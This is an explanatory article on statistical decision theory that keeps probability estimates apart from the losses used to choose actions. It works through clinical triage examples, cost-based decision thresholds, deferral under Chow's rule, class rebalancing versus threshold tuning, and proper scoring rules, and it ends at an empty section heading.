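# Specifying the Objective for Safety-Critical Decisions: Separating Probability Estimation from Action Selection

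## Why the most likely state does not settle what to do

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to choose an action when the facts that will determine its result are uncertain. A doctor who must admit a patient or send them home before the test results arrive faces such a choice, and so do the designers of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The theory's main recommendation is to estimate separately how probable each possible state is and how much harm each action would do in each state. The action to take is then the one with the lowest average harm, weighted by the probability of each state.

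A simpler policy is to work out what is most likely true and act on that. The two policies often agree, but they lead to different actions when some mistakes do much more harm than others. This is normal in safety-critical work, where one error can kill someone and the opposite error can mean an afternoon in a waiting room.

### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a clinician judges from a patient's symptoms that there is a 15% chance of an emergency, and can either refer the patient to hospital or send them home. Sending home a patient who has an emergency is a miss, which causes 10 units of harm. Referring a patient who does not have one is a false alarm, which causes 1 unit. For simplicity, assume that the two correct choices cause no harm.

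| Action | Emergency (15%) | No emergency (85%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 10 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Refer | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |

The state is the unknown fact that determines how good or bad an action turns out to be, which here is whether this patient has an emergency. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defines it more strictly as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The symptoms are the evidence, and the 15% is the probability of an emergency given that evidence. The four values in the middle of the table make up the loss function, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Loss function* defines as any non-negative function of a state and a decision, interpreted as the loss from taking that decision when that state is true.

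The last column shows the expected loss, or expected harm when the losses are harms. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0 = 1.5. Referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. A decision rule turns the evidence into an action, and the rule "choose the action with the lowest expected loss" selects referral here, even though "no emergency" is 85% likely.

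If the loss from a miss is 5 instead of 10, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.75, while referring still has 0.85, so sending the patient home is now the better choice. The symptoms and the 15% probability have not changed, so the probability alone does not determine what to do.

A modal rule acts as if the single most probable state, the modal prediction, were certain. Suppose 100 patients have the same presentation and 15 of them have an emergency. A modal rule sends all 100 home. If a missed emergency counts as 10 units of harm and an unnecessary referral as 1, this policy causes 150 units of harm, while referring everyone causes 85. But the modal rule is right about 85 patients and referring everyone is right about only 15, so comparing the policies by accuracy, the share of cases they get right, would strongly favor the more harmful one.

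The zeros in the table matter less than they might seem to, because the decision depends only on differences between actions within a state. An emergency harms the patient whatever the clinician does, but adding that harm to both entries in the "emergency" column would raise both expected losses by the same amount without changing the choice. The example also assumes that referring someone does not affect whether they have an emergency. When an action can change what happens next, the probabilities have to change with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* accordingly defines expected utility using the probability of each outcome given the act.

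Most real problems also offer a third option besides acting and not acting, which is to defer the decision, for example by ordering a test first. Savage's omelet example includes this option. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. Breaking the sixth egg straight into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg or five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. The egg is probably good, and a cook who acted on that alone would never use the saucer.

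### When the modal rule is right

Acting on the most probable state always minimises expected loss if and only if every error carries the same loss. Suppose state i has probability p(i), action i is the correct one in that state, and the loss is 0 for a correct action and 1 for a wrong one (0-1 loss). Action i is wrong whenever the true state is not i, so its expected loss is 1 − p(i), which is smallest when i is the most probable state. If every error instead carries some other positive loss c, the expected loss is c(1 − p(i)) and the best action is the same.

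The guarantee no longer holds when a miss and a false alarm cause unequal losses. Let p be the probability of an emergency, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm. Sending the patient home has the lower expected loss when pM < (1 − p)F, whereas the modal rule sends the patient home when p < 1 − p. These conditions agree at every value of p only if M equals F, though they can agree for a particular patient even when M and F differ. If M is 5 and F is 1, both conditions favor sending home a patient with a 15% chance of an emergency. At 20%, the expected loss is 1.0 for sending the patient home and 0.8 for referring, so the modal rule does avoidable harm by still sending the patient home.

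So a modal rule has an implicit loss function. In the clinic, it treats a missed emergency as no worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. Probably no clinician would agree with that, but a clinic can adopt the rule without noticing the judgement because the rule doesn't state it.

Counting all errors alike has respectable origins. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, his book on the general theory, Wald (1950) showed that when there are two hypotheses and accepting the wrong one carries a loss of 1, the best rule accepts whichever is more probable given the data. He recommended such "simple" losses for cases where the damage is hard to quantify, above all the acceptance or rejection of a scientific hypothesis. They require only that someone sort decisions into right and wrong. In an earlier paper with the same title, Wald (1949) had weakened the theory's assumptions, partly to cover losses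 that jump from 0 to 1.

But Wald did not assume that errors generally have equal losses. His running example is a factory inspector who examines a sample and then accepts or rejects a batch of goods. The loss from accepting a bad batch grows with the share of defective items, and the loss from rejecting a good batch grows as that share falls. Each loss has its own constant, so one error can be many times worse than the other. A simplified 0-1 loss may be good enough in practice, but that has to be shown for each problem, and it is not true for the patient, where a miss has a loss of 10.

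### Where the split between probability and loss comes from

The distinction between the best choice and the most likely truth is older than decision theory. The textbook chapter *Decision functions* quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1887 that Gauss and Laplace, in measuring a physical quantity, sought less the value "most probably right" than the one that "may most advantageously be assigned", given how frequent and serious the errors would be.

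Wald generalized this, beginning with a paper in 1939. He treated the loss function as "a datum of the problem". The statistician is given it from outside, along with the list of possible decisions, and then looks for a good rule. Evans (2026), in the university lectures *Theory of Statistical Inference*, still separates methods that only weigh evidence from decision theory, which is a "behavioral" approach to statistics. The key addition in decision theory is the loss function.

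Wald thought that in many problems nobody could supply probabilities for the states before seeing data, or that such probabilities might not exist. He proved a result that makes this less of an obstacle. A rule is a Bayes solution if it minimises expected loss for some assignment of prior probabilities to the states. Under very general conditions, and counting limiting cases as Bayes solutions, for every other rule there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A decision-maker who refuses to state probabilities, but wants to avoid rules that are worse in this sense, can therefore choose among the rules that someone with prior probabilities would use.

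A separate line of work started from preferences. Daniel Bernoulli had argued in the eighteenth century that the worth of a sum of money to a person differs from its cash value, which is why a prudent merchant insures a ship even though the insurance loses money on average. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed this idea formally. As EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, they began with assumptions about a person's preferences among gambles and derived a utility function from them. Utility is the opposite of loss. It measures how good an outcome is, and the person acts as if to maximise it on average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in those gambles as given. Bruno de Finetti had instead taken money as the measure of value and derived a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. *On rereading Savage* (2021)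 groups Frank Ramsey with de Finetti, though Savage credits Ramsey with deriving utility as well as probabilities from choices.

In his book, first published in 1954, Savage derived both probability and utility from one set of postulates. One postulate requires that a person who does not prefer act A to act B, nor B to C, does not prefer A to C either. Someone who satisfies all seven postulates and chooses from a finite list of acts always chooses as though they had a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and took the act with the highest expected utility. Savage thought people often flagrantly fail to behave like this. He wanted the postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

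### What separating the two makes possible

Keeping probabilities separate from losses is useful in practice because people can criticize them on different grounds. One can compare a clinician's probabilities with what later happened to the patients. Those outcomes cannot show that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, which is a judgment that the people who bear the harm can dispute. It is also possible to correct either one without changing the other. If a new blood test changes the 15% chance of an emergency, the losses stay the same. A shortage of hospital beds makes a needless referral worse without affecting the chance that this patient is ill. Different people can also do the two jobs, since a statistician may be well placed to estimate the chance of an emergency but have no special standing to say how bad a miss is. A rule that goes straight from symptoms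 to "refer" or "send home" has none of these advantages, because anyone who disagrees with its output cannot tell whether they disagree with the probability or the losses.

Separating probability estimation from action selection does not guarantee that the probabilities are objective. Savage held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different degrees of confidence, so an expert's estimate still involves some judgement.

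Recovering the two parts from behaviour alone is also harder than it looks. Savage showed that a person's choices in a simplified description of a problem can satisfy every postulate and still imply the wrong probability if the value of a prize depends on the state in which it arrives. Suppose our patient considers a bet that pays out in an emergency, and money is worth half as much to someone in a hospital bed. By Savage's formula, a patient who believes the chance of an emergency is 15% will bet like someone who puts it at about 8%. Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was remote, but admitted that he had no workable test for it. Asking people directly for their probabilities avoids this problem, but requires trusting their answers.

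Ranking actions by their average utility is open to dispute. The economist Maurice Allais posed two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain money in the first and the chance at the larger prize in the second, but no set of utilities can produce both choices. Savage initially made the same choices. He then pictured each gamble as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, and the choice over the other 11 is the same in both problems. He changed his second answer and described the change as correcting an error, but conceded that anyone who kept both preferences after careful thought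 would have to give up or modify expected utility theory.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that an expected-utility analysis is only ever an argument by analogy, which compares the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes good, but other arguments can be better. It seems strongest for decisions like the clinic's, which recur often enough that the harm that actually occurs is close to the average harm per patient multiplied by the number of patients. It is weaker for a single decision with catastrophic stakes. Wald also allowed for people who do not want to measure lives and money on one scale. They can cap the probability of the fatal kind of error and minimise the rest of the loss under that limit.

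### Three ways to get it wrong

A decision with these parts can go wrong because the probability is wrong, the losses are wrong, or the action does not follow from the two. If 15% and 10 are the right figures for the patient, referral is the right choice, but any one of these errors alone could lead to the patient being sent home.

| Fault | Chance of emergency used | Cost of a miss used | Expected loss, send home | Expected loss, refer | Action taken |
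|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.85 | Refer |
| Bad probability | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Send home |
| Bad costs | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Send home |
| Action does not follow | 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.85 | Send home |

A right decision can have a bad outcome. If the clinician refers every patient like this one, 85% of the referrals will turn out to have been unnecessary, but each will still have been the right decision on the evidence available.

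The three discharges look the same from outside but need different fixes. Better data or a better model would correct the 5% estimate. More data would not help a clinic that has underrated the harm of a missed emergency. That clinic needs to reassess the harm with the people it affects. If a clinician or a machine sends the patient home despite estimating 15% and using a weighting that makes a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, both numbers are already correct, and refining them would not fix the decision. To find out which fault it has, a clinic needs to record the probability and the weighting behind each decision, as well as the decision.

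## From costs to decision thresholds

Once a clinic has settled the costs, it can calculate the probability at which the better action changes, called the decision threshold. It can then check each patient's estimated probability against this threshold instead of comparing two expected losses each time.

### The threshold for two actions

Write c_FN for the cost of a miss and c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (M and F in the earlier example). For a patient with probability p of an emergency, referral is at least as good as sending them home when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Collecting the terms in p turns this into p ≥ t, where

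t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is r times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), which equals 0.5 only when the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, so the clinic should refer the patient with a 15% chance of an emergency. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167, and the clinic should send the same patient home.

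Most software defaults to that special case. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the standard prediction function returns the positive label when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5. Its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls the library's fixed cut-offs "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) notes that every mainstream library has the same default, and that papers on detecting card fraud almost never report using a different threshold.

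Using the default decision threshold can make a model's errors more costly than they need to be. Scikit-learn's worked example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses data on German loan applicants and counts lending to a bad customer as five times as costly as turning away a good one. On the test data, tuning the threshold to these costs reduced the total cost from 232 to 134, with no other change to the model.

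A comment in the same example gives the theoretical threshold for a 5:1 cost ratio as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. The comment's figure is the odds, and odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of 1/6. The difference is small here, but with equal costs the same mistake would set the threshold at 100%. Doctors sometimes start with a threshold and work out the relative costs from it. A 10% threshold for treatment means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*).

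### The full cost matrix

The simple formula assumes that correct choices cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a version without that assumption. Let c(i, j) be the cost of action i in state j, where 1 stands for "refer" or "emergency" and 0 for "send home" or "no emergency". The same algebra leads to

t = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)].

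The difference c(1,0) − c(0,0) is the harm that referral adds when there is no emergency, and c(0,1) − c(1,1) is the harm that it prevents when there is one. Under Elkan's conditions for a reasonable matrix, both differences are positive. If referral helped patients with an emergency and did no harm to the others, the clinic should refer everyone and would not need probabilities. If it harmed the others and did not help patients with an emergency, the clinic should refer no one.

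If the correct choices have zero loss, the general form again gives a threshold of 0.091. Suppose instead that hospital treatment prevents only half the harm of an emergency, so that c(1,1) is 5. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 10 − 5), or 0.167. The patient with a 15% chance of an emergency should go home, because the expected loss is 1.60 for referral and 1.50 for going home. A clinic that used the full 10 units would overstate how much harm referral prevents.

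Elkan also warns against measuring the costs in a matrix from different baselines. The published matrix for the German loan data has a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal. This error distorts the bank's total costs but doesn't change its decisions, because it adds the same constant to the costs of lending to and refusing a good customer, and the constant cancels when the two options are compared. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) proves that such constants cancel for any number of states. Double counting, however, could change the bank's decisions. If the bank recorded each repaid loan as a gain of 1 and each refusal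 of a good customer as a loss of 1, it would raise the probability of default at which it refuses a loan from 0.17 to 0.29.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

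A good probability can still lead to a bad decision if the cost ratio is wrong. *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach, 2019) describes a message that a filter rates as 80% likely to be spam. If the filter is set to treat blocking a genuine message as seven times as bad as letting spam through, its threshold for blocking is 87.5% and it should deliver the message. If the true ratio for this user is three, the correct threshold is 75% and the filter should have blocked the message.

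### Deferral and Chow's rule

Suppose the clinic can also defer, by ordering a blood test or asking a senior colleague, at a cost d that doesn't depend on the patient's state. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with this option. Now called Chow's rule, it is to take whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss. Deferring is better than sending the patient home when d < p × c_FN, and better than referring when d < (1 − p) × c_FP. So the clinic should defer when p lies between d/c_FN and 1 − d/c_FP.

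With costs of 10 and 1 and d = 0.5, these limits are 5% and 50%.

| Chance of emergency | Send home | Refer | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Send home |
| 15% | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Refer |

The clinic must be 95% sure there is no emergency before it sends someone home, but only 50% sure there is one before it refers them. A rule that applies the same threshold to both decisions, such as "defer unless the model's confidence is at least 90%", would be right only if both errors were equally harmful.

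There is a band only if its lower limit is below its upper limit, that is, if d/c_FN < 1 − d/c_FP. This rearranges to

d < (c_FP × c_FN) / (c_FP + c_FN).

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, states this bound and credits it to Pietraszek. In the clinic the bound is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is the expected loss of either action for a patient exactly at the two-action threshold. No patient's expected loss under the better action is higher, so a test that costs more than 0.91 is not worth ordering for anyone. The cost d has to include the cost of any mistakes the clinic still makes after the test. Hu remarks that designers can often get the costs of errors from the application but generally don't know the costs of deferring.

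Deferring takes time, so it may well be worse for a patient who has an emergency. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives the two limits for this case. If a delay causes a loss of 2 units in an emergency and 0.3 otherwise, its formulas give a deferral band from 3.6% to 26%. The upper limit falls sharply because waiting is now too harmful for a patient with a 40% chance of an emergency.

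Chow's rule is designed for ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports more than one answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model can give a confident probability for a novel case, and the rule would then act on it, so a system needs a separate check for novelty.

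### More than two states, and quantities

With several states, the best action is still the one with the lowest expected loss, but no single threshold identifies it. Suppose that 15% of patients like ours have an emergency, 30% need a doctor soon and 55% have a minor problem, and that the clinic can also offer an appointment the next day.

| Action | Emergency (15%) | Needs a doctor soon (30%) | Minor (55%) | Expected loss |
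|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Next-day appointment | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Refer to hospital | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

The appointment has the lowest expected loss, although the state it suits best has a probability of only 30%. It is a compromise whose loss is not very high in any state. A rule that first picked the most probable state and then the matching action would choose the appointment only when that state was "needs a doctor soon".

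Sometimes the decision is a quantity, such as how high to build a flood wall. Suppose each meter by which the water tops the wall costs u, and each meter of unneeded wall costs o. This cost function is called the pinball loss, and it is linear on each side, with slopes u and o. Raising the wall slightly costs o per meter if the flood turns out lower than the wall, and saves u per meter if it turns out higher. At the best height, the expected cost and saving are equal, so the flood stays below the wall with probability u/(u + o). That height is the u/(u + o) quantile of the probability distribution of flood heights.

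Suppose the highest flood over the life of the wall follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 meters and a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. If a meter of shortfall costs ten times as much as a meter of excess, the best height is the 10/11 quantile, or 3.67 meters. A wall built to the most likely level, 3.0 meters, would have a 50% chance of being too low. The accepted chance of flooding, 1/11, equals the clinic's threshold because both come from the same formula.

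Under pinball loss, the second meter of shortfall is no worse than the first, which is doubtful for a flood. Linex loss grows exponentially with shortfall and almost linearly with excess height. If e is the shortfall in meters (negative if the wall is too high), the loss is exp(ae) − ae − 1, where a positive number a sets how steep the penalty is. With a = 4, the loss is about 50 for a one-meter shortfall and 3 for a one-meter excess. At two meters, the loss is about 2,970 for a shortfall and 7 for an excess. For a normal distribution, the height that minimizes expected loss is the mean plus a/2 times the variance, which here is 3.5 meters.

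If the standard deviation doubles to 1.0 meter, the safety margin doubles under pinball loss, from 0.67 to 1.34 meters, but quadruples under linex loss, from 0.5 to 2.0 meters. Expected linex loss also depends heavily on the probabilities of extreme floods. If these fall too slowly as flood height increases, the expected loss is infinite at every wall height, so no height is best.

### Three ways to build costs into a classifier

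A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Its designers can account for unequal costs after training, by replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with t, or during training, by reweighting or resampling the data. Reweighting makes errors on one kind of example count for more. Resampling deletes common examples (undersampling), duplicates rare ones (oversampling), or creates artificial rare examples that lie between real ones, as in the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE).

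Elkan proved how much rebalancing a given set of costs requires. To make a learner that uses the threshold t0 behave as if it used t, multiply the number of negative examples (here, patients without an emergency) by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t0) / t0].

When t0 is 0.5, the second factor is 1. For the clinic, t is 1/11 and the first factor is 1/10, so the clinic should keep one in ten of the patients without an emergency, or give each of them a weight of one tenth. This multiplies everyone's odds of an emergency by ten. A patient exactly at the threshold, with odds of 1 to 10, moves to even odds, where the learner switches its prediction.

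The retrained model leads to the right decisions, but its probabilities are no longer accurate. A patient with a 15% chance of an emergency has odds of 15 to 85. Retraining changes these to 150 to 85, so the model reports a 64% chance. Because the costs are now mixed into the probability, the clinic can no longer criticize and correct the two independently. A doctor who read the 64% as a risk and applied the 9% threshold to it would count the costs twice.

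People often rebalance the two classes to equal numbers without considering costs. If 1% of patients have the condition, this multiplies the odds by 99, which is equivalent to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125, to make the two groups equally important. By Elkan's theorem, these weights imply a cost ratio of 124, even if nobody chose that ratio. The review lists such corrections among the methodological problems because they affect the predicted risks.

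Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the estimated probabilities, rather than rebalancing the data. He argued that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, apart from shifting the base rate.

### What the comparisons found

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this advice on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumors in or near an ovary, 20% of them malignant. They trained logistic regression models on four fifths of the women, with and without resampling to equalize the numbers of women with and without cancer, and tested them on the rest. All the models were about equally good at scoring women with cancer above women without. At the default threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 0.19, the share of malignant tumors in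 the training data, had much the same effect as resampling. Either way, the models found 69% to 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of the other women.

But the resampled models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four, as Elkan's theorem would predict, since the training data had 4.2 benign tumors for each malignant one. By a measure that weighs unnecessary operations against necessary ones, operating on everyone whose risk these models put above 30% would have been worse than operating on nobody.

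In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the result to other kinds of model by retraining published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling the classes to equal numbers left the ranking of patients the same or slightly worse in almost every case. It also raised the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by a median of 0.03 to 0.08 depending on the method. Undersampling raised the score of one model of undiagnosed diabetes from 0.027 to 0.184. They did not test milder rebalancing or try to correct the probabilities afterwards.

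In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tried a repair on five datasets, using two methods that combine many decision trees. Liu measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 |
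| SMOTE, then recalibrated | 0.021 |

Undersampling did by far the most damage. On a dataset with 70 negatives for each positive, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because a model trained on a different sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample also had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and balance. The good result for class weights may not carry over to simpler models such as logistic regression, where giving negatives a weight of one tenth shifts the probabilities about as much as deleting nine tenths of them.

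Liu also found that a formula for undoing the change in base rate, which corrects the predicted probabilities after undersampling, does not correct them after SMOTE. The formula works only if resampling changes nothing about each class except its number of examples, and SMOTE adds artificial examples. Fitting a correction to fresh data worked better.

The main evidence for resampling comes from Musayev, who compared methods on 45 tasks with four kinds of model, using F1, a score that combines the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct. Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average. SMOTE followed by tuning raised it by 0.076, though the median gain was 0.026 for both. SMOTE mostly helped neural networks, which gained 0.170, while logistic regression gained almost nothing. Thirty of the tasks used synthetic data, and F1 does not include a cost ratio, so a higher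 F1 need not mean less harm. Still, the result is a reason not to rule out resampling for neural networks.

For a decision with known costs, the evidence favors training on the original data and moving the threshold. If resampling improves a model's ranking of cases, users can recalibrate its probabilities before applying the costs.

### Noisy estimates near the threshold

Moving the threshold away from 0.5 makes some errors in the probabilities matter more. If a patient's true chance is 15% and the model estimates 5%, the error changes the decision at a threshold of 9% but not at 50%. O'Brien and colleagues show the same effect in a three-class simulation where a model counted the same evidence twice, which made its probabilities too extreme. The model's error caused many wrong decisions when costs were unequal, but none when they were equal.

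When the errors are systematic, one remedy is to tune the threshold on held-out data. If a model's estimates are always half the true value, the best threshold on its scale will also be half as high. The tuned threshold is specific to one cost ratio, so anyone who changes the ratio has to tune again. Deferral rules are also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal with such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

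Random noise is a different problem. Margineantu (2002) pointed out in *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* that a decision depends only on which side of the boundary the probability falls, so improving the probabilities everywhere may be wasted effort. His methods train many decision trees and use the spread of their scores for a case to estimate how likely the score is to fall on each side of the boundary. On some tasks, they did better than some of the best methods based on probability estimates.

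There is no obvious reason for the spread of the trees' scores to change the decision, because expected loss is a linear function of p. If the clinic thinks a patient's chance is equally likely to be 3% or 21%, it should make the same choice between referring and sending home as it would for a firm 12%. The spread can help if the average of the scores is biased. Noise close to the threshold also does less harm than it seems to, because choosing the wrong action adds |p − t| × (c_FN + c_FP) to the expected loss, which is only 0.1 units for a patient whose true chance is 10%.

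The spread matters more when the clinic can defer. Referring the patient at 12% has an expected loss of 0.88. If that 12% is firm, a better estimate would not reduce the loss. If the true probability is equally likely to be 3% or 21%, the clinic could find out which, then send the 3% patient home with an expected loss of 0.30 or refer the 21% patient with an expected loss of 0.79. The average is about 0.55, so deferring is worthwhile if it adds less than about a third of a unit of loss. Chow's rule with a single fixed d would treat a patient with a firm 12% and one with an uncertain 12% alike.

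## Estimating the probabilities a decision will use

A threshold of 9% helps the clinic only if about 9% of patients with an estimated 9% risk have emergencies. Nobody can observe an individual patient's chance of an emergency, only whether the patient had one, so the people who train a model have to use yes-or-no outcomes to reward good probabilities.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

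A scoring rule grades a reported probability q against the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient had an emergency and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q when y is 1 and −ln(1 − q) when y is 0. Lower scores are better for both.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p can expect the best score by reporting p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score, the expected score from reporting q is

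p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected logarithmic score, written as a loss, has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) in q. This slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected logarithmic score is also minimized only at q = p.

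Some natural-looking scores, such as absolute error, fail this test. The expected value of |q − y| is p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. The table shows the expected scores for the patient whose true chance of an emergency is 15%.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.150 | 0.150 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.493 |
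| 15% | 0.255 | 0.128 | 0.423 |
| 30% | 0.360 | 0.150 | 0.484 |

A model trained to minimize absolute error would learn to output 0% for this patient. This is again the modal prediction, and it omits the information the clinic needs.

The developer trains the model to minimize its average score over past cases. If the model has to give every patient in a group the same probability, its average Brier or logarithmic score for them is lowest when that probability equals the share who had an emergency. The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, so it does not cover one who also gains by misleading the decision-maker.

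### What a good score says about decisions

As explained earlier, an error in the probability does harm only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold, and it then adds (c_FP + c_FN) × |p − t| to the expected loss. This formula comes from subtracting the expected loss of referring the patient from that of sending them home:

p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = (c_FP + c_FN) × (p − t),

because c_FP equals (c_FP + c_FN) × t. With costs of 10 and 1, sending home the patient with a 15% chance costs 11 × (0.15 − 0.0909) = 0.65 units, which is the gap between the original 1.50 and 0.85. An estimate of 5% causes this loss, and so does an estimate of 9%. An estimate of 40% causes none.

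Proper scores are closely related to these losses. Rescale the costs so that they add up to 1, with a false alarm costing c and a miss costing 1 − c. The threshold is then c, and a clinic refers the patient if q is at least c. If the patient has no emergency, the report q causes a false alarm at every threshold up to q. If the patient has one, it causes a miss at every threshold above q. Adding up the losses over all thresholds gives

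- no emergency: ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2
- emergency: ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.

Doubling these gives q² and (1 − q)², which are the Brier scores for the two outcomes. So a model's Brier score is twice the average loss of decision-makers who rely on it and whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the factor of 2, which does not affect how models rank.

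In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of threshold losses like this one. Conversely, every such sum is a proper score. The scores differ only in how they weight the thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining forecasts, gives the weight for the logarithmic score as 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is three times as large at the clinic's threshold of 9% as at a threshold of 50%, and about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1%.

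A good score under a proper scoring rule therefore means good decisions on average over many cost ratios, but not necessarily at the ratio a given clinic uses. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a true chance of 15% and the other half 60%. For these two groups, model A outputs 5% and 60%, and model B outputs 15% and 75%.

| Excess over a perfect model, per patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
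| Brier score | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Harm at costs 10 and 1 | 0.325 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks model A higher, although using model A means sending home every patient with a 15% chance. Model B has larger errors, but they don't change any decisions at this threshold. The logarithmic score ranks the models correctly here because it gives more weight to low thresholds. If the harms from each kind of error were different, the logarithmic score could rank the models incorrectly.

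One response is to choose the weights deliberately. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that report their chance of completing a task. It weights thresholds in proportion to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1), where the designer picks α and β. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight peaks at a threshold of 25%, and the score is still strictly proper because every threshold between 0 and 1 gets some weight.

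Flores and colleagues go further and average only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This answers an objection from medical statisticians that the Brier score includes cost ratios no clinician would accept. But the restricted score is no longer strictly proper. It would not penalize a model for giving 90% to a patient whose true chance is 60%, since no threshold in the range lies between the two.

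Few researchers use proper scores to evaluate classifiers. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers reported accuracy, which corresponds to a single threshold of 50%. The Brier score and log loss were rare.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

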